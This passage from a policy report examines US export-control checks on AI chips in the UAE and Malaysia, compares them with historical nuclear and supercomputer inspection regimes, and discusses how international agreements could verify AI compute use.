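UAE officials also complained about what their country got in return. One objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in Country Group D:4, which then included Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen, and pointed to the UAE's nuclear and space cooperation with the United States. Officials said Washington had never explained how a country could earn a better classification and that its rules kept changing. "As a partner we need stability," one said. The formula assumes that an operator that accepts checks will get its chips. If cooperative hosts can still lose access when a new administration takes office,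 they have less reason to accept checks.

BIS gave the UAE a better classification in July 2026, citing both the country's export controls and its support in the war with Iran. Other governments may therefore conclude that siding with Washington in a war matters as much as a good inspection record.

The UAE has also limited what foreign governments can see. Microsoft and G42 are building a cloud service for the Emirati public sector that encrypts its data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that US providers hold abroad. According to G42, a foreign government using such a law could obtain the service's data but not read it. An export control officer could still count the servers and ask for a customer list, but would probably learn little about what the customers were computing.

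### Malaysia

Data centers accounted for 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government wants to protect that investment, and so far it has responded to American pressure mainly by writing its own rules, such as the export permits it introduced in July 2025.

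On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centers disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, they import. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that applicants would have to name the operator and location of each planned site. Six days later, after BIS had released its remote-access rule, Johari told operators to comply and said he would ask Washington to clarify how the rule applied to services for third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

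He later said operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. His ministry did not yet have information from operators about their Chinese customers, and the government does not expect to bring a data center bill to parliament until 2027. Operators need US licenses for large Chinese customers by 17 February, so Malaysia may have no legal right to the customer information before then.

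Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators had signed them with their clients. Colocation operators, which rent out space and power for other companies' servers, may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Tan recommended a secure reporting channel that would let the authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial information, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

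Under Johari's plan, BIS would go through the Malaysian government to check on operators. If the Americans need confirmation, he said, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm," according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the state news agency Bernama. This arrangement intrudes less on a government's sovereignty than letting foreign officers into private buildings, and it could give BIS import figures to compare with sellers' reports. But the government's confirmation would be reliable only if its own checks were, and Johari did not say whether operators would have to list serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites.

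Johari's handling of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, shows how quickly a host government's position can change. On 12 November he said the government had no plans to investigate the company because he could not see which law it might have broken. By 18 November Reuters was reporting an investigation. Between those dates, BIS had published its threat against countries that tolerate evasion, but the scandal at Nvidia was also drawing attention to Speedmatrix. Johari still wanted to see shipping manifests before blaming any tenant for illegal re-exports.

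Malaysia can comply without giving up most of its data center boom. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to shift toward American customers (The Business Times, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*, 2026). The construction companies they follow work mainly for American cloud providers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which can avoid the new license requirement by reporting their shipments. Operators with Chinese customers will bear much of the cost.

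### Objections and refusals

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offended governments that considered themselves close partners of the United States. It put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier. The European Commission objected the day the Biden administration announced the rule, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

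Microsoft argued on behalf of other middle-tier countries, naming Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to GeekWire. Smith wrote that Beijing was using the rule to tell countries that they "can't rely on the US", as quoted in Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025). Microsoft had a commercial interest in these countries, but Emirati officials had described similar Chinese pressure to CSIS a few months earlier.

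Countries could also reduce their dependence by using open models, whose weights anyone can download. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled hardware unless the developer published them. This exemption gave middle-tier countries a reason to publish their own models and use Chinese ones.

Most of these complaints were about a country's rank and the limits on how many chips it could buy, so we can't infer from them whether Poland or India would have refused to let a BIS officer into a data center.

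The best-documented refusals of visits involve goods other than AI chips. India kept US officials out of some sites until 2003, and China has left requests unanswered. The 60-day deadlines that BIS set in October 2022 raised q for Chinese companies, and the formula would predict the increase in checks that followed. Such deadlines don't work as a threat against a company that already expects to get nothing from the United States.

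A threat to stop sales also fails if the seller doesn't carry it out. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections were blocked, but Speedmatrix reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips for another eight months. Other operators could reasonably have concluded that they would lose little by turning inspectors away.

### What the companies asked for

Cloud and chip companies have fought sales limits harder than they have fought security requirements. In comments BIS published in early 2024, businesses warned against controls on remote access before BIS had imposed any, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). Microsoft opposed an across-the-board ban on remote access by Chinese companies but proposed mandatory cybersecurity requirements for all providers of AI computing infrastructure (Weber, 2024, *Microsoft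 suggests Commerce Dept. adopt mandatory cybersecurity controls for AI chip providers*). The rule BIS issued in November 2026 sets a threshold for Chinese customers rather than banning them.

Microsoft similarly asked the Trump administration to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers but keep its key security provisions, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy*. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had been one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE under the previous administration, largely because of the "substantial work" it had done to meet their conditions. A company in that position benefits from strict conditions because many of its competitors can't meet them.

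Oracle opposed the security requirements too. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) objected that the rule tied validated end-users to BIS "in perpetuity" and to FedRAMP High, which requires outside audits every year. Glueck saw no reason for thousands of ordinary commercial data centers to meet that standard. He also asked how the rule would treat national clouds that other governments control, or banks that run a provider's cloud in their own buildings. In his December 2024 post, he called the reporting duties "most likely unacceptable to many countries".

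Yet Glueck wanted the government to look at the largest data centers, find out "who controls them, and who the customers are," and regulate only those. He meant sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas the November 2026 rule applies once 758 H100s are rented to Chinese companies. Oracle therefore accepted disclosing customers in principle, but only at sites more than a hundred times as large as BIS's threshold.

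Trade groups focused on whether the rules would work. The Software & Information Industry Association's *AI Export Control IFR Coalition Letter* (2024), a joint industry letter, argued that exporters could monitor national caps only by adding up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors. This is a strong objection. If a country's cap is 50,000 chips and Nvidia has shipped 30,000, Nvidia can't tell whether an order for 15,000 more would exceed the cap unless it knows what AMD and others have sold there. The letter also expressed doubt that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system, and the inspector general's findings on unfinished end-use checks support that doubt.

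The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called export controls an important tool for national security but warned against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Nvidia has since told its cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA. That is just under the share at which BIS says the 2023 headquarters rule already required a license, although BIS considers a data center's total computing power, not only new business.

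These companies have said much less in public about visits by US officials. Neither of Glueck's posts mentions them, though one objects to outside audits. G42's license documents list inspections among the company's duties, and Nvidia now plans to inspect customers' sites itself. Companies may dislike visits less than customer disclosure because a visit usually takes a day or two, while disclosure may permanently drive away customers who want secrecy.

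### An outside auditor at home

Some American companies have also agreed to outside checks at home. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to NDTV Profit and the Associated Press. Microsoft and Oracle did not sign. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could break it without losing a license or paying a fine. It suggests that the signatories can tolerate an outside auditor in principle, but not that they would let a government inspector into their data centers.

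### Would they accept international inspectors?

Companies that accept US checks already have much of what an international inspector would need, including compliance staff, chip inventories and procedures for identifying customers. Malaysia is also building a national record of GPU imports. A common standard could even save companies money. The G42 executive wanted one, and SIIA has complained about duplicate duties for cloud providers. An operator that already keeps a list of 10,000 chips for BIS would spend little to show the same list to a second inspector.

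American companies' acceptance of BIS checks, however, is weaker evidence than it seems that they would accept international inspections. Microsoft and Oracle are subject to US law wherever they operate, and the inspectors who visit their foreign data centers work for the US government. If an officer learns how Microsoft arranges its servers or what a customer pays, the information stays with a government that Microsoft can lobby and sue. An international team might include people from countries whose companies compete with Microsoft. Treaties can restrict what inspectors take away, but the companies' experience with BIS doesn't show whether they would trust such restrictions.

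G42 and the Malaysian operators are better evidence because BIS is a foreign agency to them. They have accepted its demands despite losing some confidentiality and sovereignty, so foreign inspection is possible. But they did so in exchange for American chips, and an international body would have no chips to withhold. Unless the supplying countries agreed to stop sales to anyone who refused its inspectors, q would be close to zero and even cheap checks would be hard to justify.

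The bargain also gives the supplier no reason to accept inspections itself. BIS's end-use checks take place abroad, and the new remote-access requirement does not cover chips in the United States. A data center in Texas would not lose any foreign supply by refusing an international inspector, so Washington would have to require it to admit one. The same applies to Chinese data centers that run on Chinese chips. The US checks therefore offer some evidence about how importing countries would respond to international inspection, but almost none about how the United States and China, where the largest AI developers are, would respond.

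## Has US inspection abroad become international inspection before?

The United States has handed its foreign inspections to an international body once, in the 1960s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over American checks on nuclear exports. Governments founded the Vienna-based agency in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and keep it out of weapons programs. By contrast, checks on exported supercomputers remained between the United States and each buyer, and the groups of countries that coordinated export controls during and after the Cold War have never had inspectors.

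### American inspectors in foreign reactors

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, in a program called Atoms for Peace. The United States then signed "agreements for cooperation" with individual countries. It supplied reactors or fuel, and each recipient promised not to use them for military purposes and let American officials inspect them. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings, Washington meant these inspections as an interim measure. As early as 1956, US agreements provided for consultations on transferring the inspections to an international agency.

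The inspectors planned their visits every six months, and how often they visited a facility depended on factors such as the type of reactor and the amount of nuclear material there. They compared the plant's records with American ones, counted the fuel elements and checked serial numbers where the shipping papers listed them. They used a portable gamma-ray detector to confirm that the fuel contained enriched uranium. At research reactors they also reviewed the experiments in detail to make sure that none served a military purpose. Counting servers in a data center corresponds only to the inventory checks, not to the review of experiments.

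The inspections depended on good relations between two governments. In January 1965 an inspector accounted for all of the roughly three kilograms of enriched uranium that the United States had sent to Indonesia. By April Senator Albert Gore was asking what would happen to the agreement if the two countries broke off relations. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the government was studying the question.

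### How the duties moved to the IAEA

The IAEA's statute allowed it to inspect projects it had assisted, activities that a country volunteered, and items covered by an agreement between two countries if both asked it to. The last provision made the transfer possible. But the IAEA first needed rules for its safeguards, the nuclear term for the accounting, monitoring and inspection that confirm an item stays in its permitted use. Its governing board approved the first rules in January 1961, for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat.

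The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first transfer agreement on 23 September 1963. The text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), set up this procedure:

1. Japan promised not to use the American equipment and material for any military purpose.
2. The two governments jointly told the IAEA about each shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival, and gave the type, quantity and recipient.
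3. The IAEA added the items to an inventory, unless it replied within 30 days that it could not apply safeguards to them. It sent both governments the inventory every three months.
4. IAEA inspectors checked the items on the inventory.
5. The United States suspended its own safeguards rights over an item for as long as the item stayed on the inventory.

Washington only suspended its rights. The agreement ran for four years, and any party could end it on six months' notice, after which the American rights would presumably have revived. That made the transfer much less risky for the United States than giving up its rights permanently. If Japan had broken its promise and failed to correct the breach, the IAEA's board could have cut off assistance and called on the United States to demand its equipment back.

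The agreement also placed duties on the United States, which could not use plutonium from the listed Japanese reactors for military purposes and had to give IAEA inspectors access to that plutonium, or an equivalent amount, on American soil. BIS's end-use checks impose no similar duties on American data centers.

IAEA safeguards then expanded, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by Fischer, a former senior official of the agency. In June 1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 countries, covering 36 reactors. By June 1970 its board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and four other plants. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.3 million in 1970. Not all of these agreements were transfers from the United States, but Seaborg counted 12 American transfers by April 1965, and 20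 partner countries had by then accepted IAEA safeguards in principle.

In 1965 the IAEA had 11 inspectors, from countries including Argentina, Burma and the Soviet Union. BIS also had 11 export control officers in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

### Who resisted, and what changed their minds

According to Fischer, every US partner that had accepted American inspectors, except Japan, objected to international ones. The others apparently preferred inspectors from a friendly country to unknown officials who might come from a hostile one. Likewise, Gulf and Malaysian governments that accept BIS officers might not accept inspectors from elsewhere.

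According to an Israeli press report that a congressman raised in 1965, Israel feared that unfriendly elements within the IAEA might embarrass it by repeatedly designating inspectors it would have to refuse. The IAEA reduced this problem by consulting each country informally before assigning inspectors. Its rules also let a country reject an inspector and required at least a week's notice of most visits.

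India objected to the system itself. In June 1958 it proposed that the IAEA should not yet set up a safeguards division. The Soviet Union and its allies, Egypt and Indonesia supported the proposal, but the board rejected it by 17 votes to 6. Governments that would have to admit inspectors could see that the nuclear weapon states and most of Western Europe would not have to.

Western Europe's exemption was an American decision. In 1958 the United States let Euratom, the nuclear agency of the six founding members of what became the European Union, inspect its own members' use of American supplies. The head of the IAEA protested to Eisenhower, but he and the State Department thought it more important to strengthen European institutions and tie West Germany to them. Euratom also had a working inspection system, and the IAEA did not. The decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe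 until 1978.

The United States used its position as a supplier to overcome the other objections. Many agreements were coming up for renewal, and the partners still needed American fuel. Washington offered only short renewals to countries that refused IAEA inspection. It extended Israel's agreement by just nine months in 1964, then offered ten years once Israel accepted inspection. In terms of the bargain described in the last section, the partners had a lot to lose by refusing and good reason to think they would lose it.

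The United States also opened four of its reactors to the IAEA, both to show that inspection was tolerable and to train the inspectors. One was the Yankee power plant in Massachusetts, which could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. Two of the first three inspections there were unannounced, and an Argentinian inspector arrived alone for the third.

The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in June 1963. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was fear of a West German nuclear program, although better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis also played a part. Moscow had also helped China toward a bomb before the two countries fell out. In 1965, the board approved fuller inspection rules without a dissenting vote.

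### From separate agreements to a treaty

The transfer agreements covered only what a supplier had sent. A country could build another reactor with its own materials and keep it closed to inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, closed this gap for its members. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate toward disarmament.

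According to Bunn's *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), the biggest issue that American and Soviet negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had not resolved by 1966 was how to verify the ban on making weapons. After the treaty took effect, 48 countries worked out a model inspection agreement in eight months. The West Europeans and Japanese would not ratify the treaty until they knew what inspection would involve, and their agreements came into force only in 1977. Euratom kept its own inspectors, who worked alongside the IAEA's.

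Inspection became weaker in some respects in exchange for near-universal membership. On routine visits, inspectors normally looked only at material that a country had declared, and only at points in the plant agreed in advance. Iraq's secret weapons program, which came to light in 1991, showed how much a country could hide outside those limits. The nuclear weapon states stayed largely exempt, although the United States later agreed to let the IAEA inspect civilian sites on its own territory. According to DTRA's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, that agreement grew out of concerns in the treaty negotiations. It took effect in December 1980, 17 years after the agreement with Japan.

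### India's supercomputer

In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made most of the world's supercomputers, which scientists used to forecast weather and weapons designers used to simulate nuclear explosions. The United States, working with Japan, required many foreign buyers to follow a security safeguard plan, which set rules on who could use the machine and for what.

India's purchase of an American supercomputer took years to negotiate. The government wanted a Cray XMP-24, which Washington considered too advanced. During the talks, The Christian Science Monitor reported that India opposed letting Americans operate the computer or make surprise inspections because it saw both as infringements of its sovereignty. India also showed interest in a Japanese machine. Many Indians believed that the United States had then dropped both demands.

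India settled for a less powerful computer, and the two governments signed in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The minister K. Natwar Singh defended the choice in a written answer to parliament's upper house, saying that the XMP-14 had the same processors as the machine India had wanted but less capacity, and that it met the country's needs (Rajya Sabha, 1987).

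The machine went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it was under direct US security until 1994, and the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. So if the earlier report was right, India avoided having American operators but still had an American security presence.

Such plans came closer than almost any later export control to checking what a computer computes. A later sample plan from BIS provides for inspections that analyze the programs run on the machine, compare current and archived usage logs with the license, and confirm that every user is acceptable. The buyer also signs on behalf of everyone who uses the computer remotely. BIS therefore regulated remote users through license conditions on the hardware long before the November 2026 rule.

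Security plans worked only where US officials could visit the site. A US interagency committee voted against one sale to Israel because the site was off-limits and, as someone at Cray put it, the computer "was going into a black hole." The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the rules then changed, and computers below 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the speed measure of the time, no longer needed a security plan. The sale could go ahead, although officials still couldn't visit the site.

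### The visits that Congress required

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the speeds at which computers needed an export license and sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included India, Pakistan, China and Israel. GAO criticized the decision because the government had not worked out how such countries could use the computers for military purposes.

Congress responded in a 1997 defense law. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before they sold high-performance computers to third-tier countries. Commerce had to visit every machine after delivery, even if the export had not needed a license. The law set no deadline for the visits.

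GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reported that Commerce completed visits for only 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year, or 27 percent. Commerce rated all 104 visits favorable. Nearly two-thirds of the other 286 computers had gone to China, which did not agree to an arrangement for visits until June 1998. Commerce thought it would be futile to ask to visit computers that had arrived before then.

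The perfect score covered only the 104 checks that Commerce had finished. One unfinished check found that two computers had possibly gone to a military user. GAO also found that visits confirmed where a computer was but were much less useful for establishing how its owner used it. Without a security plan to work from, a visiting officer had no particular right to examine the computer's programs.

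Meanwhile, widely available computers had overtaken the 1995 control levels, as BIS explained around 1999. Industry analysts expected tens of thousands of computers above 2,000 MTOPS within months, and companies planned to sell single chips that fast by early 2000. The government kept raising the control thresholds, so fewer sales needed licenses, plans or visits. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later noted that members of Congress might try to repeal the controls in the 1997 law.

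No international body ever took over these checks. By the time anyone might have set one up, officials no longer thought most of the machines were worth inspecting.

### The export-control clubs

The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, from 1949 to 1994. CoCom kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China without approval, and any member could veto an exception. It relied on each government to investigate its own companies.

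A Japanese case exposed the weakness of that arrangement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. An informant wrote to CoCom, which passed the matter to the Japanese government. The government at first accepted the company's denials, and the full story emerged only in 1987. Malaysia has proposed that BIS ask the Malaysian government to confirm where chips are, and this proposal has the same weakness.

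The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and now has 42 members. They agree on control lists and exchange information about some sales, but each government decides what to license, and none can veto another's exports. Wassenaar has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors. It is also poorly suited to controlling AI chips, because Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists, while neither China nor Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is a member.

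### Would AI chips follow the nuclear path?

Five conditions help to explain why only the nuclear checks became international.

| Condition | Nuclear exports | Supercomputers | CoCom and Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency able to inspect | IAEA, with a statute that allowed transfers | None | None |
| Agreement among suppliers | The US, Canada and Britain, with Soviet support from 1963 | The US and Japan | Agreement on lists but not on inspection |
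| A bargain for the inspected countries | Fuel and reactors, later the NPT | One machine for one buyer | None for the countries the lists were aimed at |
| Something inspectors could measure | Uranium and plutonium | Programs and usage logs | No inspection |
| Lasting scarcity | Decades | A few years | Depended on the item |

No international agency exists that could take over BIS's duties for AI chips. The IAEA existed before the United States transferred any inspection duties to it, yet nearly ten years passed between Eisenhower's proposal and the agreement with Japan. Its inspectors also had time to learn. Henry Smyth, the American representative, told Congress in 1965 that most inspections so far had been of very small reactors and that the real test would come with big power plants. A new agency for AI chips would probably have to start with the big sites, because small ones matter less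 for training the most powerful models.

American rules reach nearly every advanced chip made in Taiwan, so Washington can attach conditions to most of the world's supply with less help than it needed in 1963. But China makes its own AI chips, which complicates agreement among suppliers, because one that sells without inspections could undercut one that insists on them. The Atomic Energy Commission gave the same warning about reactors in 1965. The Soviet Union came to support international inspection because it promised some check on West Germany, a country the Soviets feared. The United States and China share no such fear of a third country, and each worries mainly about the other.

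The bargain also differs from the NPT's, which let countries that accepted inspection keep their access to nuclear technology. BIS uses its chip controls mainly to deny the best chips to China and other D:5 countries, even if they admit inspectors. The January 2026 rule on older chips such as the H200 comes closest to an exception, since Chinese buyers can get them by accepting conditions on security and customers. But those conditions place no limits on American data centers, whereas the nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate about their own arsenals.

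Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because an inspector with an accurate list can account for 10,000 chips exactly. In 1967 the IAEA sent ten inspectors to watch a plant in New York State process ten tons of used fuel, and they accounted for all but just under 0.3 percent of the material. That was a good result, because some material is always lost to pipes and measurement error.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when inspectors need to check how chips are used. A government that wanted plutonium for a bomb generally had to remove it from the inspected plant, so inspectors could look for missing material, but a company can train a forbidden model without moving any chips. Used reactor fuel also contains physical evidence of its history, which laboratories could measure when they processed it, while a chip keeps no such record of its past work. The supercomputer plans are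 a better model, but they covered single machines under close supervision. A cloud provider with thousands of customers would have to collect and protect far more logs, and many customers would refuse to show an inspector their programs.

Scarcity may be the most important difference. Plutonium is still hard to make and as dangerous as it was in 1963, but a given amount of computing power gets cheaper every few years. The newest chips may stay scarce because very few factories can make them, so an agency could keep its work manageable by inspecting only the largest collections of them. An agency that enforced a fixed threshold, like the one in the November 2026 rule, would have to keep raising it, as the US government did for supercomputers in the 1990s.

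## Could these checks become multilateral inspection of AI compute?

The IAEA could take over American nuclear inspections because it had rules about what its inspectors should check. Governments have not agreed on such rules for AI. Researchers have worked out how countries could check each other's compliance with rules such as a limit on the size of training runs or a requirement to test powerful models before release. Their proposals show what a treaty would need and how much of that the American checks could provide.

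### What an agreement would have to verify

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of how they produced it. Inspectors could compare the copies with the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centers. Some, such as satellite images, need no help from the suspected country, while others need its consent or special hardware.

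Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm about a country:

1. It trained and ran its AI models in the way it declared.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, follow the agreed rules.
3. Its known data centers did no other large-scale AI work.
4. It has no hidden data centers, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rules.

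A country that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues would apply the system only to organizations that use thousands of advanced chips over several months.

How closely inspectors would need to watch a data center depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which ban training runs above a certain size. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations and the loosest at 10^27. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second, though real training might achieve 40 percent of that. The time it would need is

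operations ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^18) seconds

This site would reach 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^25 in about 29 days, but 10^27 would take eight years. Inspectors could almost ignore it if the limit were 10^27, but a violation of a 10^24 limit could begin and end between two monthly visits.

### Checking the computation

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose a developer trains a model for 29 days on 10,000 H100s and saves a copy every ten minutes, which divides the run into about 4,200 segments. If 5 percent of the segments are false, inspectors who repeat 58 at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Repeating 58 segments would take about 97,000 chip-hours, or four days on a cluster of 1,000 chips.

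Both sides would have to trust that cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors could supply and guard the chips while the inspected country controlled what information left the building. They also warn that a developer might fake records of training that never happened, so inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

Repeating declared work does not reveal undeclared work. To detect it, Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure the chips' power use, which inspectors could compare with the declared total. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the measurement is off by 5 percent, 360,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed, enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations. An operator could exceed the 10^24 limit undetected in two months, but would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^25.

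Other devices could record data traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that monitors the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. It supplies evidence of how a customer used the chips, but someone still has to check it against the rules. The method also does not cover undeclared chips.

Chips could also sign certificates of what they had computed. This would give the clearest view, but researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of advanced chips, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a feature designed by Nvidia. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

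*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could not verify compliance with rules about data-center computations today but probably could after five years of serious work. They would need to build special monitoring hardware and at least one data center that both sides had inspected and trusted. Baker and colleagues also think that the hardware methods need substantial research. Interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work could begin sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

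### Finding undeclared sites

Smaller data centers are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. But only one open study supports this 10-megawatt detection threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better.

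BIS's threshold for remote access is about 760 H100s. A hidden site of that size would be too small for satellites to identify reliably, so a treaty with a similar threshold would depend on records of who had received chips.

Existing records of where AI chips are and who owns them are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but estimate that around a million would still be unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for many hidden sites, though most of them are probably in ordinary use by companies that nobody has counted.

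### The US tools beside a treaty's needs

| Function | What the US tools supply | What a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | License applications, and suppliers' monthly reports for some shipments to five countries | A regular list of every member's large sites and their uses |
| Chip inventory | Sellers' records and Nvidia's monitoring software for some customers | A record of each advanced chip from factory to disposal |
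| Site visits | 1,840 checks on all kinds of goods in 2025, with the host's cooperation | International inspectors with a right of access |
| Knowledge of users | Customer checks by suppliers and operators | Identities of those responsible for large AI projects |
| Knowledge of the computation | Descriptions by operators and customers | Sensors, repeated training segments and tests of models |
| Undeclared sites | Tips, shipping records and intelligence | The same, plus satellites and inspections on demand |
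| Penalties | Fines, prosecution and loss of future chips | A response that members agree on and that can deter powerful countries |
| Reciprocity | None: the checks apply to recipients abroad | The same duties for the United States, China and other members |

The November 2026 rule concentrates on customer checks by computing providers, which only two of the eight treaty proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include inspections on demand. A limit on training applies to every customer, but BIS has to know whether a customer is Chinese to decide whether a license is necessary.

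BIS's tools are more useful for counting chips and punishing companies. Baker and colleagues list export controls among the penalties countries could use against a treaty violator, but they would matter much less to the United States, as one of the suppliers, than to importers.

### A Gulf data center under both systems

An Emirati company that is not on BIS's list of approved recipients wants to install 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers near Abu Dhabi. Its supplier needs a license, and BIS can attach conditions, such as security requirements or a right of inspection. The supplier must also ask about the data center's customers. After delivery, an export control officer might visit to count a sample of servers and compare the customer list with contracts, but a visit is not guaranteed.

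Under a treaty modeled on the proposals, the UAE would declare the site and the company would submit a list of its chips. Inspectors could check that list against factory records and install sensors in the building. The company would report its chip use each month, and inspectors would compare its reports with the sensor readings and repeat parts of its training runs.

The two systems would also disagree about what counts as a violation:

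| Event at the data center | US rules | Treaty with a limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| The company secretly sells 63 servers to a buyer in China | Violation, which an officer could find by sampling | Violation, which inspectors could find in the same way |
| A Chinese company rents 2,000 chips to train a small model | Violation without a license | No violation if the company declares the work |
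| An American company trains a model above the limit | No violation | Violation, which sensors and repeated segments might reveal |
| The company moves 1,000 chips to another building it owns without telling anyone | Violation only if its license restricts the location | Violation, and hard to detect if nobody is tracking the chips |

An officer's check that every server is in place would be useful for both export controls and treaty inspection, but a finding that no customer is Chinese would leave treaty inspectors with almost all of their work still to do.

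### What chemical weapons inspectors can do

Researchers often use the IAEA as their model, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through its tools one by one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better guide to reciprocity because it bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, including the United States and China. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, not for the government that supplied the chemicals.

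American chemical plants are subject to these inspections too. BIS writes the rules for them and escorts the international inspectors. So BIS, which also sends officers abroad to check chips, already has experience hosting international inspections.

The convention also limits what inspectors may see. A routine visit to a plant that handles the second most tightly controlled group of chemicals can last up to 96 hours, and the organization normally agrees on the details with the host country in advance. No treaty sets comparable limits on BIS visits, so a company that thinks an officer has asked for too much cannot appeal to common rules.

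Members can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Once the inspectors arrive in the country, the host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours and give the inspectors some access inside it within 108 hours. By comparison, BIS waits 60 days after a missed check before it begins the process of putting a Chinese company on the Unverified List.

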